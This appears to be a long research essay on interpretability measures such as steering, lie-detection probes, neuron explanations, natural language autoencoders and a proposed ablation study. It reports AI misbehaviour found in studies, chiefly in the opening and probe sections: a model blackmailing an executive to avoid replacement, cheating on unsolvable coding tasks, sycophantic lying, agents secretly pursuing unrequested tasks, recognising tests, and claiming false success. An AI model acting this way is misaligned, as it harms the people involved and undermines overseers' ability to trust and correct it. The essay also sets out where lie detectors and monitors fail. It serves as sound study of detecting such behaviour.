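Steering also changed how often the model behaved badly. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned that another AI would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Pushing the activations towards "desperate" by 5% of their typical length raised this to 72%, and the same push towards "calm" lowered it to zero. These runs used an early version of the model, because the final one recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail. In a set of programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time with strong steering away from "desperate" and about 70% with strong steering towards it. Some of the transcripts in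 which it cheated contained no sign of desperation, so reading the activations might reveal something that the text doesn't.

Mild steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but stronger steering reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant would not have predicted the result.

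The readings also reflect only the emotion relevant to the current stretch of text. Across eight prompts, readings taken just before the model replied correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings taken at the end of the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues then trained a probe to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state, whether or not it showed in the words. The probe did much better than chance on new examples of the same kind, but on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little to do with emotion.

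### When a lie detector meets a new kind of lie

Lie-detection researchers have run many tests of whether readings carry over to new contexts. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) warns that a probe can be nearly perfect on data like its training examples and worse than guessing on other data. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen honest answer above a randomly chosen lie. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a detector that always gets the order backwards scores 0.

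Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In the language model Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. A single direction can therefore cover every kind of lie in the collection, but the researchers had to include sycophantic lies in the training data to find it.

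Ying and colleagues accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred by comparing each probe's direction with that of a probe trained on the new dataset, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. The comparison helps explain the failures, but it isn't much use for predicting them. Training the second probe requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those can test the first probe directly.

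The general direction was also better for detecting falsehoods than for preventing them. In a smaller Llama model, steering along it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased it.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. In their first test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. Most probes did well, but they could have succeeded just by noticing the character's instructions. In the second test, both kinds of answer followed the same instructions, so this clue was gone.

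A third test separated whether an answer was true from whether it followed the instructions. The prompt was to write the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the true answer appeared in round brackets and a false one in square brackets. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth breaks the format |
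|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the last test, the four earlier probes ranked most of the false answers that followed instructions above the true answers that didn't. Truthfulness and following instructions went together in their training data, so they had partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. The new probe's training data included questions where the model was instructed to give a wrong answer. The new probe still uses a single direction, so the earlier probes failed these tests because of their training examples, not because they used one number.

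Other hidden clues probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and on two similar ones, but only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's instructions.

Even a perfect result on new topics can be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography made no mistakes on science or history. But every lie followed an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned only to recognise the invitation. Accuracy can also depend on which layer the probe reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes from early layers worked almost perfectly on simple statements but got nearly every negated one wrong, while probes from middle layers handled both.

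A reading can reverse during a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B. They included examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, so that the probe would not just track what the model was about to say. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI discussed its own consciousness. Readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but readings for questions about consciousness reversed, so answers that had scored as factual at the start now scored as false. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

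Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role a conversation gives it. If so, the direction might have a consistent meaning, such as "true according to the current character". But anyone using it to check facts would get the wrong answer without warning, and the probe would still pass the check on basic science questions.

Some researchers have responded by using more than one direction. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general probe for deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while using the best probe for each type of deception would have raised it by 0.108. However, they chose the best probes after seeing the results, and someone monitoring a model may not know which type of deception to expect.

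Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, instead trained probes on 163,016 varied transcripts. Their most powerful probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens. It scored up to 0.987 at detecting AI agents that were secretly working on a task the user had not requested, a setting quite unlike most of its training data. The probe is much more complicated than a direction reading, but Wentworth requires only a simple output, and the probe still returns a single number.

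### Steering that works on average

Steering is similarly inconsistent. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two language models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured how quickly the desired answer's lead over the alternative grew as they added more of the steering direction. On several datasets, the lead shrank for almost half of the questions, which would not show in an average over the dataset.

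Some of this had nothing to do with the trait. On some datasets, steering worked better when the desired answer was option A, and on others when it was option B, even though Tan and colleagues had shuffled the options before finding the direction. When they changed the prompt's instructions, the directions that had worked best usually still worked best, but the effects were weaker on average.

Braun repeated this kind of test on one of the same models and looked for an explanation. A direction is the average difference over many pairs of answers, and those differences may vary widely. If one pair differs by (3, 4) and another by (3, −4), the average is (3, 0), which doesn't match either well. Steering was more reliable on datasets where the individual differences pointed in similar directions and where the two groups of activations overlapped less along the average direction.

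Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They divided the squared length of the difference between the two averages by the total variance within the groups. In the flattery example the squared length is 25, so a total variance of 50 would give a ratio of 0.5. They computed the ratio on half of each dataset, and it had a correlation of 0.76 with the average effect of steering on the other half. A developer could use it to guess which directions are worth trying. But it describes a whole dataset, so it can't identify the individual questions on which steering will backfire.

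### When a concept needs more than one number

The failures so far might come from badly chosen directions, or one number along a straight line might be the wrong way to describe many concepts. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq separates three assumptions that people often make together: that each concept a model uses is a single number, that a dot product can read this number from the activations, and that the activations are the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its concept's direction. Bushnaq guesses that the second is mostly right and the other two are wrong.

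Bushnaq shows how the third could fail by imagining a model that describes a thousand animals using fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model look up facts about elephants, so they read the elephant direction. Other parts read the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies. Both readings are meaningful, but they overlap because the elephant direction is a combination of attributes. Adding up all the animals and all the attributes would count the same activation twice.

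Someone objected that the attributes must then be the real units. Bushnaq replied that a circuit for facts about elephants would become a tangle of fifty connections if researchers described it in terms of attributes. This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list of a model's concepts, but less so for a single reading, because the elephant reading would still work.

The first assumption matters more here. Language models represent the months of the year in a loop, for example, with December next to January. Suppose the loop is a perfect circle and we read it along the line from January to July. April and October would get the same reading, because both are halfway between the two ends. Steering in a straight line from January to July would also pass through the centre of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any month.

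*The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example of the second problem. The company trained a small model to predict the next image of a car driving in a valley. The model's activations for different positions of the car lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills, but when they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled, or the car jumped to a different place because the line had crossed another part of the curve.

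The car's position is still one number, which we could read by measuring the distance along the string. The example is therefore evidence against using straight lines more than against using single numbers. Other concepts clearly need several numbers. Goodfire notes that image models represent colours on surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 directions to account for 70% of the differences between the roles their models played.

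But a number can predict something about a concept without describing it completely. The January-to-July reading can't distinguish April from October, but it could still predict fairly well whether a text will mention snow. The axis for the assistant's character omits most of what separates an angel from a demon, yet readings at one end of it were very rarely followed by harmful answers. Even Goodfire describes linear models as "surprisingly powerful". Temperature is useful because the details it leaves out don't affect which way heat flows. Researchers have to check separately for each behaviour whether the details a direction reading leaves out affect it.

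### One component's share of a reading

Most of the readings above describe the state of the whole model at some layer, while Wentworth wanted a number for one part. A reading along a direction in the residual stream is easy to split into one number per component, because the components' contributions to the stream add up, and so do their readings. In the flattery example, a head that adds (1, 2) to the stream contributes 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 to the reading.

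A large contribution doesn't guarantee a large effect, because later components may not use it or may cancel it out. The effect can also change with the prompt. For example, Yang, Cho and Inoue used a related method to find their recognition heads, which mattered much less when the labels were arbitrary.

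## Would a written explanation serve better than a number?

A written explanation could mention something nobody thought to look for, while a direction reading can only measure a concept that someone has already chosen. But Wentworth used a network that writes explanations as the example of how not to automate interpretability.

### What people's reports measure

Wentworth's objection in *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?* to training a network on researchers' explanations applies even if the network imitates them very well. A perfect imitator of people's reports of hotness would still be wrong about the steel and wooden spoons.

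One commenter replied that it depends on what we want to measure. A manufacturer who wants to know how hot a saucepan handle feels should ask people to hold it, because the feeling depends on the material as well as the temperature. Psychologists say that a measure has construct validity if it captures what they mean to study. People's reports may be the most valid measure of something that exists only in their heads. Reports can also be fairly precise. If many people rate the same thing and mostly agree, their ratings can predict other things reliably, but not with the near-perfect reliability Wentworth wants.

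Another commenter answered that it is very unclear what human reports measure. They probably combine sensory cues in a way that suits everyday purposes. To predict where the reports will go wrong, we would need to know which cues people use and why, and a network trained to imitate the reports can add errors of its own. Someone else guessed that Wentworth's real worry was extrapolation beyond what people can judge. Nobody can report how a furnace at 350 °C feels to the touch, so the network would have no examples to learn from, but Regnault's air thermometers worked at about that temperature.

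The case for reports is strong when people define the concept, as with rudeness or flattery, but much weaker for attention heads. Removing a head raises the loss by the same amount whatever anyone believes about it, so a researcher's description of the head is an opinion that an experiment can check.

### Scoring descriptions of neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automatically checked written descriptions of neurons. They showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron in GPT-2 was active and asked for a short description. One description, quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Using only the description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on a text. The description's score depends on how well these predictions correlate with the real activations,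 as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) explains.

A description is scored on how well it predicts activations, not on how closely it resembles what a person would write. OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but most of them predicted poorly. Just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

Even a high score shows only that a description predicts when a neuron is active, but Wentworth wants to know what a part does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or count sentences. The description "active on full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

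Descriptions based on a neuron's strongest activations can also mislead. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the strongest activations account for a very small percentage of the neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind its weaker activations are often very different. They propose describing each neuron as a weighted combination of concepts, so the description would still include numbers. Researchers also disagree on how to score descriptions, and according to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), different papers often use different scores without a theoretical justification.

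### From activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe a model's state at one moment rather than a neuron's usual behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built each NLA from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and outputs an estimate of the activation. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to write text that leads to a closer estimate, while the reconstructor learns to estimate the activation more accurately from the text.

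The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

The errors are average squared distances. If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the NLA gives an error of 3, the fraction is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached fractions between 0.6 and 0.8.

Wentworth's objection seems not to apply to this score, which uses no human reports, but before the two copies learn from reconstruction, they go through a stage that closely resembles the plan Wentworth criticised, with an AI model in place of the human researchers. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one stops. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations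 from the guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they needed this stage. In early experiments without it, some NLAs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post from a 2026 research training programme, tested how much the opening guesses matter. The experimenters trained two NLAs on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and the other starting from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the ordinary NLA explained 70% of the variance and the other explained 68%. Another Claude model then checked the NLAs' claims against the text that the small model was reading. On average, it judged 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims to be true, compared with 0.7% of the other's.

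Reinforcement learning had also reduced the share of the ordinary NLA's claims that were true, which was 21% beforehand. It did remove useless material. When Claude ended every guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. But a false statement can remain if it helps the reconstructor.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a good reconstruction shows that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "cats" when the input is about dogs. The reconstructor can learn to produce the dog activation from the word "cats" and match the original perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations and translating them into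 French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the information doesn't depend on the exact wording, but translation would also preserve a consistent mix-up of cats and dogs.

The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 explained only 61% of the variance but was much more truthful than the ones for the small model, so reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to truthfulness. The Opus NLA's claims were true 64% of the time when they were about a text's theme, 28% when they named a person or thing, and 24% when they gave a detail.

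Researchers can reward explanations directly for being true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, as judged by a language model. The explanations became substantially more accurate, but using this reward throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. The judge can also check only claims about what the model being explained has read, not claims about its reasoning.

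### What the explanations have helped to find

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data.

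Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test of NLAs on a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. An AI agent had to work out the motive without seeing the training data. The agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

Explanations can reveal information that a model has but doesn't report accurately. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify people's native languages from essays they had written in English. It did better when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the essays. The same was true when it guessed the age of a blog's author and the period of a book, with almost all of 32 phrasings of the question.

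Editing an explanation can change what a model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the prompt that gave a reward for even ones. The model almost always chose an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activation at a single token, which made odd answers much more common.

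They conclude that the explanation captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer. For Wentworth's purposes, this dispute matters less than whether the effect is reproducible. The effect was fragile, since the model's choice between odd and even changed with small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't work through Anthropic's public interface. In a similar test, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation of how the model planned to end a rhyme, and the new rhyme appeared only about half the time.

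An NLA also describes the whole residual stream at one layer, not a single component. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original models' activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word. For most of the models, an NLA's description of the difference revealed the word. Removing a head also changes the stream, so an NLA might be able to describe that change, but the description would cover only one prompt.

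### Text is easy to read and hard to compare

An NLA explanation is easy to read, but two explanations are harder to compare than two numbers. The verbalizer may also write different explanations for the same activation, whereas a direction reading changes only if the activation does.

To compare explanations, researchers turn them into numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. They generated explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript, had a language model mark those that mentioned a test, and counted the transcript as aware if at least one did. By this measure, the model was aware in 16% of tests for destructive behaviour while coding and on 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users.

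These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. Suppose one explanation in 1,000 mentions a test by mistake, independently of the others. About 5% of transcripts would then wrongly count as aware with 50 tokens, and about 39% with 500. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare sets of transcripts. The measure rose and fell as expected when they made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing. But Šekrst and Geld point out that it would have done the same if the activations represented only how artificial the prompts looked.

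### Turning an explanation into a prediction

Others can test a written explanation if it implies that some change will alter the model's behaviour. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". The function multiplies "max" by a random fraction, rounds down and adds "min". If "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers.

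One possible explanation is that Gemma treated "max" as the largest possible result because of its name. If so, renaming the two numbers without changing the calculation should prevent the mistake. With the names "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers. If it had been just as common with those names, the explanation would have been wrong. Gemma still made the mistake with "upper" and "lower", but not with "multiplier" and "offset". The AI agent that investigated the mistake wrote its final explanation after seeing these results, so a stricter test would use a different function.

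Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to test interpretability tools. They gave an AI model a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt and asked whether the change would make a large difference to a particular behaviour. Letting the AI model consult an NLA as well didn't help. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, its AUROC fell by about 0.01, which is indistinguishable from no change. The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. For changes that did make a difference, the explanations clearly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the questions.

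Numbers did no better. Sparse autoencoders, which give each feature a strength as well as a label, didn't help either. The comparison was demanding because a capable model can work out a lot from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that these tools do better on models with implanted secrets because the prompt never mentions the secret, so it stands out. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt.

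Written explanations might still give researchers ideas about what to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the Russian answers. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for likely causes. In every case, each model included the right cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An NLA may therefore add little once someone has noticed a strange behaviour. It could add more by finding behaviours that nobody has noticed, but that would require reading a great many transcripts. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

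## How would researchers find such a number and test it?

Researchers could derive a better number from theory, or they could measure many things and look for a pattern. Thermoscopes and Hammett's constants both came from measurement. A candidate has to pass the same tests either way.

### Starting from theory

John Wentworth describes two research programmes. One studies physical systems, such as the gas discussed earlier, to find out which summaries any observer would end up using. In the other, researchers would train networks of several designs on data such as videos of physical objects, then look for things that all the networks represent in the same way. The hope is to learn how patterns in data become fixed in the weights without having to know the patterns beforehand.

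The first programme is further along, but natural latents identify only the information a good summary must contain, not the form it should take. The sum and difference of two numbers contain the same information as the numbers themselves, for instance, yet a law may look simple in one form and complicated in the other. The programme also lacks a general method for working back from a summary to the details. To generate a realistic arrangement of molecules in one small region of a gas, we would first need a realistic arrangement of the molecules around it, which is the same problem again. The second programme has some foundations, but Wentworth says none of them answers its central question.

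John Wentworth points to an earlier sketch of the kind of result that would help, though he warns that it is probably the wrong approach. In the sketch, two electronic components sit in a row, each with adjustable settings. Training adjusts both until the pair reliably passes on a signal, so that a low input voltage gives a low output voltage and a high input gives a high output. The components must therefore share a convention about which voltages between them count as low and which as high. Once that convention is fixed, each component can use any settings that respect it, regardless of which of its own allowed settings the other uses.

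If the sketch is right, training will tend to reach a convention that many combinations of settings satisfy. Suppose a convention that accepts a wide range of voltages leaves 1,000 workable settings for the first component but only 10 for the second, which has to work across the whole range. That makes 10,000 combinations. A stricter convention might leave 200 and 100 settings, which makes 20,000 combinations, so training would be more likely to reach it.

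The logarithms of these counts add up, as entropies do. Under the best convention, accepting a slightly wider range would give the first component as much freedom as it took from the second. The sketch doesn't go this far, but the condition resembles thermal equilibrium, in which a small transfer of energy raises one object's entropy as much as it lowers the other's. The rate at which a component gains or loses freedom as the range widens would then be its counterpart to temperature. However, every connection between components would have its own rate. One commenter noted that all parts of the air in a room share the same pressure and temperature, whereas each convention in the sketch applies only to the components on either side of it.

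Another commenter doubted that trained networks have much freedom left, because training can always use spare weights to predict text slightly better, if only by memorising more of it. The commenter suggested looking at one piece of text at a time, since the weights that store the location of the Eiffel Tower can change without affecting predictions on most texts. But then each component would have a different amount of freedom in each context, which would produce another effect table. The sketch gives no reason to expect one number per component to summarise that table.

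Some readers of Wentworth's 2025 update object to the whole approach. One compared it to a mistake Francis Bacon saw in Aristotle's followers, who went straight from a few examples to a general theory. Another argued that looking for the formula for good concepts is like looking for the formula for a strong economy, because both involve many separate ideas. If the same is true of components, we should expect many partial laws and no single number behind them. The ideal gas can't settle the dispute, because the critics object that such simple cases are unrepresentative.

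A further objection is that the sketch counts only the settings that work at the end of training, without considering whether training can reach them. A solution with 1,000 parts might be useless until every part is in place. Training moves in small steps, so it could find such a solution only by luck, and the expected time grows exponentially with the number of parts. If the network can instead learn the solution in pieces that have at most 50 parts and each help a little, the time depends mainly on the size of the largest piece. What a network learns would therefore depend on which useful pieces training can reach.

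### Starting from regularities

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more optimistic about laws that researchers notice first and explain later. Researchers can measure a neural network completely, unlike most things scientists study. They can record every weight, activation and gradient, and easily repeat an experiment.

One example is the sharpness of the loss, meaning how steeply it curves in its most curved direction. When a typical network trains on all its data at every step, the sharpness rises and then levels off near 2 divided by the learning rate, which is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1. Above 20, each step overshoots the lowest point by so much that the weights end up further from it. If the curvature in some direction is *s* and the weights are a distance *x* from the lowest point, one step moves them to (1 − 0.1*s*)*x*.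 A curvature of 15 gives −0.5*x*, so the weights overshoot but end up closer. A curvature of 25 gives −1.5*x*, so they end up further away. In real networks, these growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Nobody has yet fully explained why the sharpness rises to begin with.

Sharpness describes a whole network, but Simon and colleagues also mention regularities in single layers. After training, a network's final output tends to be most sensitive to the input directions that its first layer amplifies most. This rule connects fixed weights to behaviour, as Wentworth's number would. Its predictions are often very accurate, though not exact, but it describes the layer with a whole matrix rather than one number. In large language models, each layer reduces one measure of prediction error by roughly the same factor. Because that factor is nearly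 the same for every layer, it can't be used to distinguish them.

Simon and colleagues report that the quantities that best follow simple laws are usually totals or averages over many weights and examples. They also caution that most such totals and averages follow no simple law, or don't appear to until someone plots them against the right variable. Hammett's rates, for example, form a rank-one table only after we take logarithms. Researchers should therefore try several scales, but each extra scale increases the chance of finding a pattern by luck.

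Two of the objections that Simon and colleagues answer about their programme bear on a component's number. The first is that the behaviour we care about is too high-level for a theory of weights and gradients. They partly agree. They compare their theory to physics and interpretability to biology, and they expect the theory to be too low-level to explain meaning by itself. Such a theory might explain why a head has a strong effect without explaining why the effect is on French. The second objection is that we need a theory of data instead, and they reply that we need both. A one-number law has the same two parts, since it assigns a number to each component and a sensitivity to each context.

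Another worry is that everything in a network affects everything else. If behaviour results from countless tiny causes, a concept as clean as pressure may not exist. Someone discussing Wentworth's research recalled a complaint in a biology paper that its diagram of a cell's signals showed everything affecting everything else. The same person suspected that living things have clean concepts because an organism has to control itself, and a brain could hardly move a hand if it had to manage every cause separately. But someone else pointed out that evolution can divide the same job in different ways. The muscles that move a fish's fin are inside its body, while a dolphin's flipper contains fingers with their own muscles. A network could likewise have clean parts that don't coincide with its attention heads, and another network could divide the work differently.

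A simple law can hold even when the parts of a system interact. Gas molecules collide constantly, and temperature is useful because those collisions erase nearly every other detail of the gas's earlier state. Researchers would need to test whether the interactions in a network also leave a simple pattern in its components' effects.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that interpretability as a whole depends on the unproven conjecture that people can understand the methods networks use to handle new examples. Whether one number per component can predict what the components do is a separate question. People might come to understand a network as a system of many interacting parts, none of which has a number that predicts its behavior in every setting. They might also find a number that works before they understand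 why, as the makers of thermoscopes did.

### An illustrative study

The following illustrative design uses the 128 attention heads of Pythia-1B, whose weights are public. It leaves out the MLP blocks, which are larger than the heads, because including them would make a number that only separated large components from small ones seem more predictive than it is.

The researchers collect 200 contexts in 20 families of ten, such as legal documents or computer code. For each context, they take 50,000 tokens of text, replace one head's output with its average over a fixed general dataset, and record how much the loss rises. Repeating this for every head fills an effect table with 25,600 entries. This requires processing about 1.3 billion tokens, which would take a modern AI chip a few hours.

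Next, before fitting anything, they set aside five whole families, or 50 contexts. Holding out single contexts would make the test too easy, because contexts in the same family are similar, as one set of contracts is to another. They fit the law to the other 150 contexts and give each context equal weight, so that a few large effects can't dominate the fit.

A new context also needs a sensitivity, just as a new reaction needed a value of ρ. The researchers estimate it by averaging over 16 reference heads chosen at random beforehand. They then predict the effects of the other 112 heads in each of the 50 contexts, for 5,600 predictions in total.

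Researchers repeat the fit with two and three numbers per head. More numbers always fit the original 150 contexts at least as well, so they compare only the predictions for the held-out contexts. If a second number clearly improves those predictions, the first was leaving out something that carries over between contexts.

If one number per head predicts the effects well, two controls help show why. In the first, the researchers randomly shuffle the effects among the heads within each context. Each context keeps the same effects, but they no longer belong to particular heads, so a law that depends on the heads should fail. The second control is an untrained network of the same design. Its loss is already about as high as guessing would give, so removing a head would hardly change it. The researchers therefore measure how much the predictions change in the trained and untrained networks. If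 one number per head works as well before training as after, it probably reflects the head's position in the network rather than what the head has learned.

Researchers also need a second way to measure the components, because attribution methods disagreed so badly about the same ones. They could apply Regnault's test by filling the table again, this time replacing each component's output with its output on an altered prompt instead of its average output.

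The last comparison is with a second model that started from different random weights. Its heads won't match the first model's heads one for one, so researchers have to measure their numbers again. But the sensitivities might carry over, just as ρ in chemistry belongs to the reaction, whichever substituent is attached. If the sensitivities from the first model also predict effects in the second, the law describes something about the text as well as about one network.

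The researchers should write down what counts as failure before they see any results. They could use these thresholds, where a comparison between two heads is "clear" if their effects differ by more than three times the measurement error.

| Test | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Which of two heads matters more in a held-out context | Wrong in over 5% of clear comparisons |
| The same, for heads in the same layer | Wrong in over 10% of clear comparisons |
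| Two numbers per head | Error on held-out contexts falls by over a quarter |
| Shuffled table or untrained network | Predictions are about as good |
| Second instrument | Over 5% of clear comparisons reverse |
| Second model | Sensitivities from the first model don't work |

The exact thresholds are arbitrary, but 5% is generous compared with the standard for a thermometer. A failure in the last row would be less serious than one in the first, because the number could still be useful within a single model. The researchers would also have to report how many comparisons were clear, since a law that holds for the few heads with large effects may be useless for the rest.

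Earlier results suggest that average ablation effects would fail. Ji and colleagues ranked Pythia-1B's components twice, once on artificial brackets and once on ordinary ones, and roughly one pair of components in four changed order between the rankings. Legal documents and computer code have much less in common than those two versions of one task.

Even if the test succeeded, researchers would still have to remove every head of a new network in many contexts and fit the results to get its numbers. Hammett could measure σ in a single reaction, so the next step would be to look for one quick measurement, perhaps from the weights or from a single reference text, that gives the same numbers as the full fit.

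### Choosing different components

A failed search might mean that the heads were the wrong units. Suppose four heads have these effects, in hundredths:

| Head | French | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 2 |

No law with one number per component fits these components, because A matters more than B for code but less than B for French. But if the effects add, A and B together have an effect of 4 on both kinds of text, and C and D together have an effect of 8, so one number per pair is enough.

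Wentworth expects difficulties like this whenever researchers choose units for convenience. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which often makes networks seem hopelessly messy. Wentworth thinks the mess may come from guessing that the units are neurons, or directions in the activations, instead of discovering which units are natural for the network. Simon and colleagues list a precise definition of a network's features as an open problem in the field, so nobody can yet say what the right units are.

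Researchers could use this defence to excuse any failure, because there is always another way to divide a network. There are about 3 × 10⁷⁸ ways to sort 100 heads into pairs, and some of them would probably fit a one-number law by luck. The researchers should therefore choose the new units using the original contexts, test them on families of text not used in the search, and set a limit on how many divisions they will try. They should also avoid merging too much, which makes the law trivial. If the whole network were one component, the table would have a single row, and such a table always has rank one.

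New units also have to be specific enough to be useful. A and B together have the same effect on French as on code, but someone who wants to repair the model's French still needs to know that B contributes three times as much to French as A does.

### Could AI run the search?

An AI agent could carry out much of this study, because a computer can automatically check the predictions on new contexts. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that in many evaluations over the previous year, agents made progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

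*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. Each model received a fixed research problem, designed experiments one after another and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. On eight tasks from AI research, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half as much computing, an estimated advantage of 2.3 times (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about one-thirtieth as much. The experiments in the illustrative study are simpler than open-ended research, so an agent this good could probably choose contexts and controls well.

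But TasteVal supplies the problem, whereas researchers looking for a component's number have to notice a pattern that nobody has specified. Wentworth thinks most of an instrument's value comes from this step. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested something closer to it. They asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its own mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI will claim to have succeeded anyway.

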